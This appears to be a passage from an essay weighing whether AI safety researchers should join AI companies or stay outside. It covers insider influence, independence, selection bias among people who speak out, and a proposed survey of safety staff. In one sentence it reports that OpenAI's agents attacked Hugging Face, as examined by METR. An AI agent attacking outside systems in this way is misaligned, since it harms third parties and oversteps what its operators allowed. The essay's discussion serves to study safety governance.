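Coxon replied that the same reasoning keeps the race going. He compared it to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which each character wants to carry because somebody worse might take it. In his thread he added that trying to speed up alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. CA23 also raises a practical difficulty. Anthropic's apparent strategy is to get ahead and then use its lead to do safety research, but judging by recent performance, that lead could be less than a month.

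The record of what insiders have won does not settle whether decision rights for safety teams change what AI companies do. When Nathan Calvin of Encode asked what Anthropic really stood for, he pointed to its $500 billion in computing deals and its withdrawn pledge to pause. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered by citing costly choices, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists may be accurate, but neither shows what Anthropic would have done with fewer safety staff, or with the same staff and less authority.

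### Staying outside

The main argument for staying outside AI companies is independence. A reader who replied to Hubinger's request for criticism worried that Anthropic had hired a very large share of the AI safety field, especially its most competent people. The reader thought that a workplace influences what people notice in ways that are hard to track, even when they are honestly trying to do what matters.

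Suppose 240 safety researchers work for AI companies and 60 work elsewhere. If 20 of the 60 join the companies, the companies' safety staff grows by about 8 per cent, while the number of safety researchers free to criticise them falls by a third. Scrutiny of the companies may weaken even if each of the 20 has good reasons to join.

Insiders reply that independent critics often do not know enough. METR could show how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI let it examine the evidence and gave it Korbak as a guide. Coxon's warning carried weight partly because he had spent three years at the two companies he criticised. Someone who had never worked at either might have reached far fewer people with the same posts.

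Safety staff can also resign in protest only once. Coxon told NPR that he wanted to speak out during the "brief window where people are listening", and that he might later work for a regulator or another outside body. Days after he resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The resignation may have encouraged Amodei, but it can hardly have been the only cause, because he had signed a similar letter in July.

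The two sides disagree less about whether insiders have influence than about what they give up to have it. Someone who believes a company would behave the same without her should leave if her work speeds it up. Someone who can block a launch, or report concerns to a committee that can, has a better reason to stay. That reason is weaker if taking the job means she can never tell anyone that the company ignored her.

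### Who gets heard

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak, who are not a representative sample of safety staff. Those who leave are more likely to be disappointed. Those who speak while still employed are probably more likely to be senior enough to be hard to dismiss. Someone whose right to live in the country depends on her job may agree with Coxon entirely and say nothing.

Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, and 50 of them think executives ignore their objections. Over a year, 30 of the 50 resign, and the company replaces them with people who think executives listen. The share who feel ignored falls from 25 to 10 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind and the executives behave as before. An internal survey would show an improvement, while a journalist who interviewed the 30 people who left would find that all of them felt ignored.

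New York Magazine's cover feature on people who had quit AI companies, which thezvi describes, can show what happened to the people interviewed, but not how common their experience was. A company that points to its satisfied employees is using a sample skewed the other way.

An outside researcher could avoid much of this by putting the same questions to everyone who held a safety job in a given year, including those who left, and keeping their names from the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want challenges to come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through, so the survey should also record who decides each person's pay. The survey would be most useful if the researcher ran it before a company granted its safety team a veto and again a year later. The researcher would have to ask about particular decisions, such as whether the person had objected to the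 last launch, when, to whom, and what changed afterwards, because an employee who says only that she feels heard might have influence or might be in the position of the workers at Harwood.
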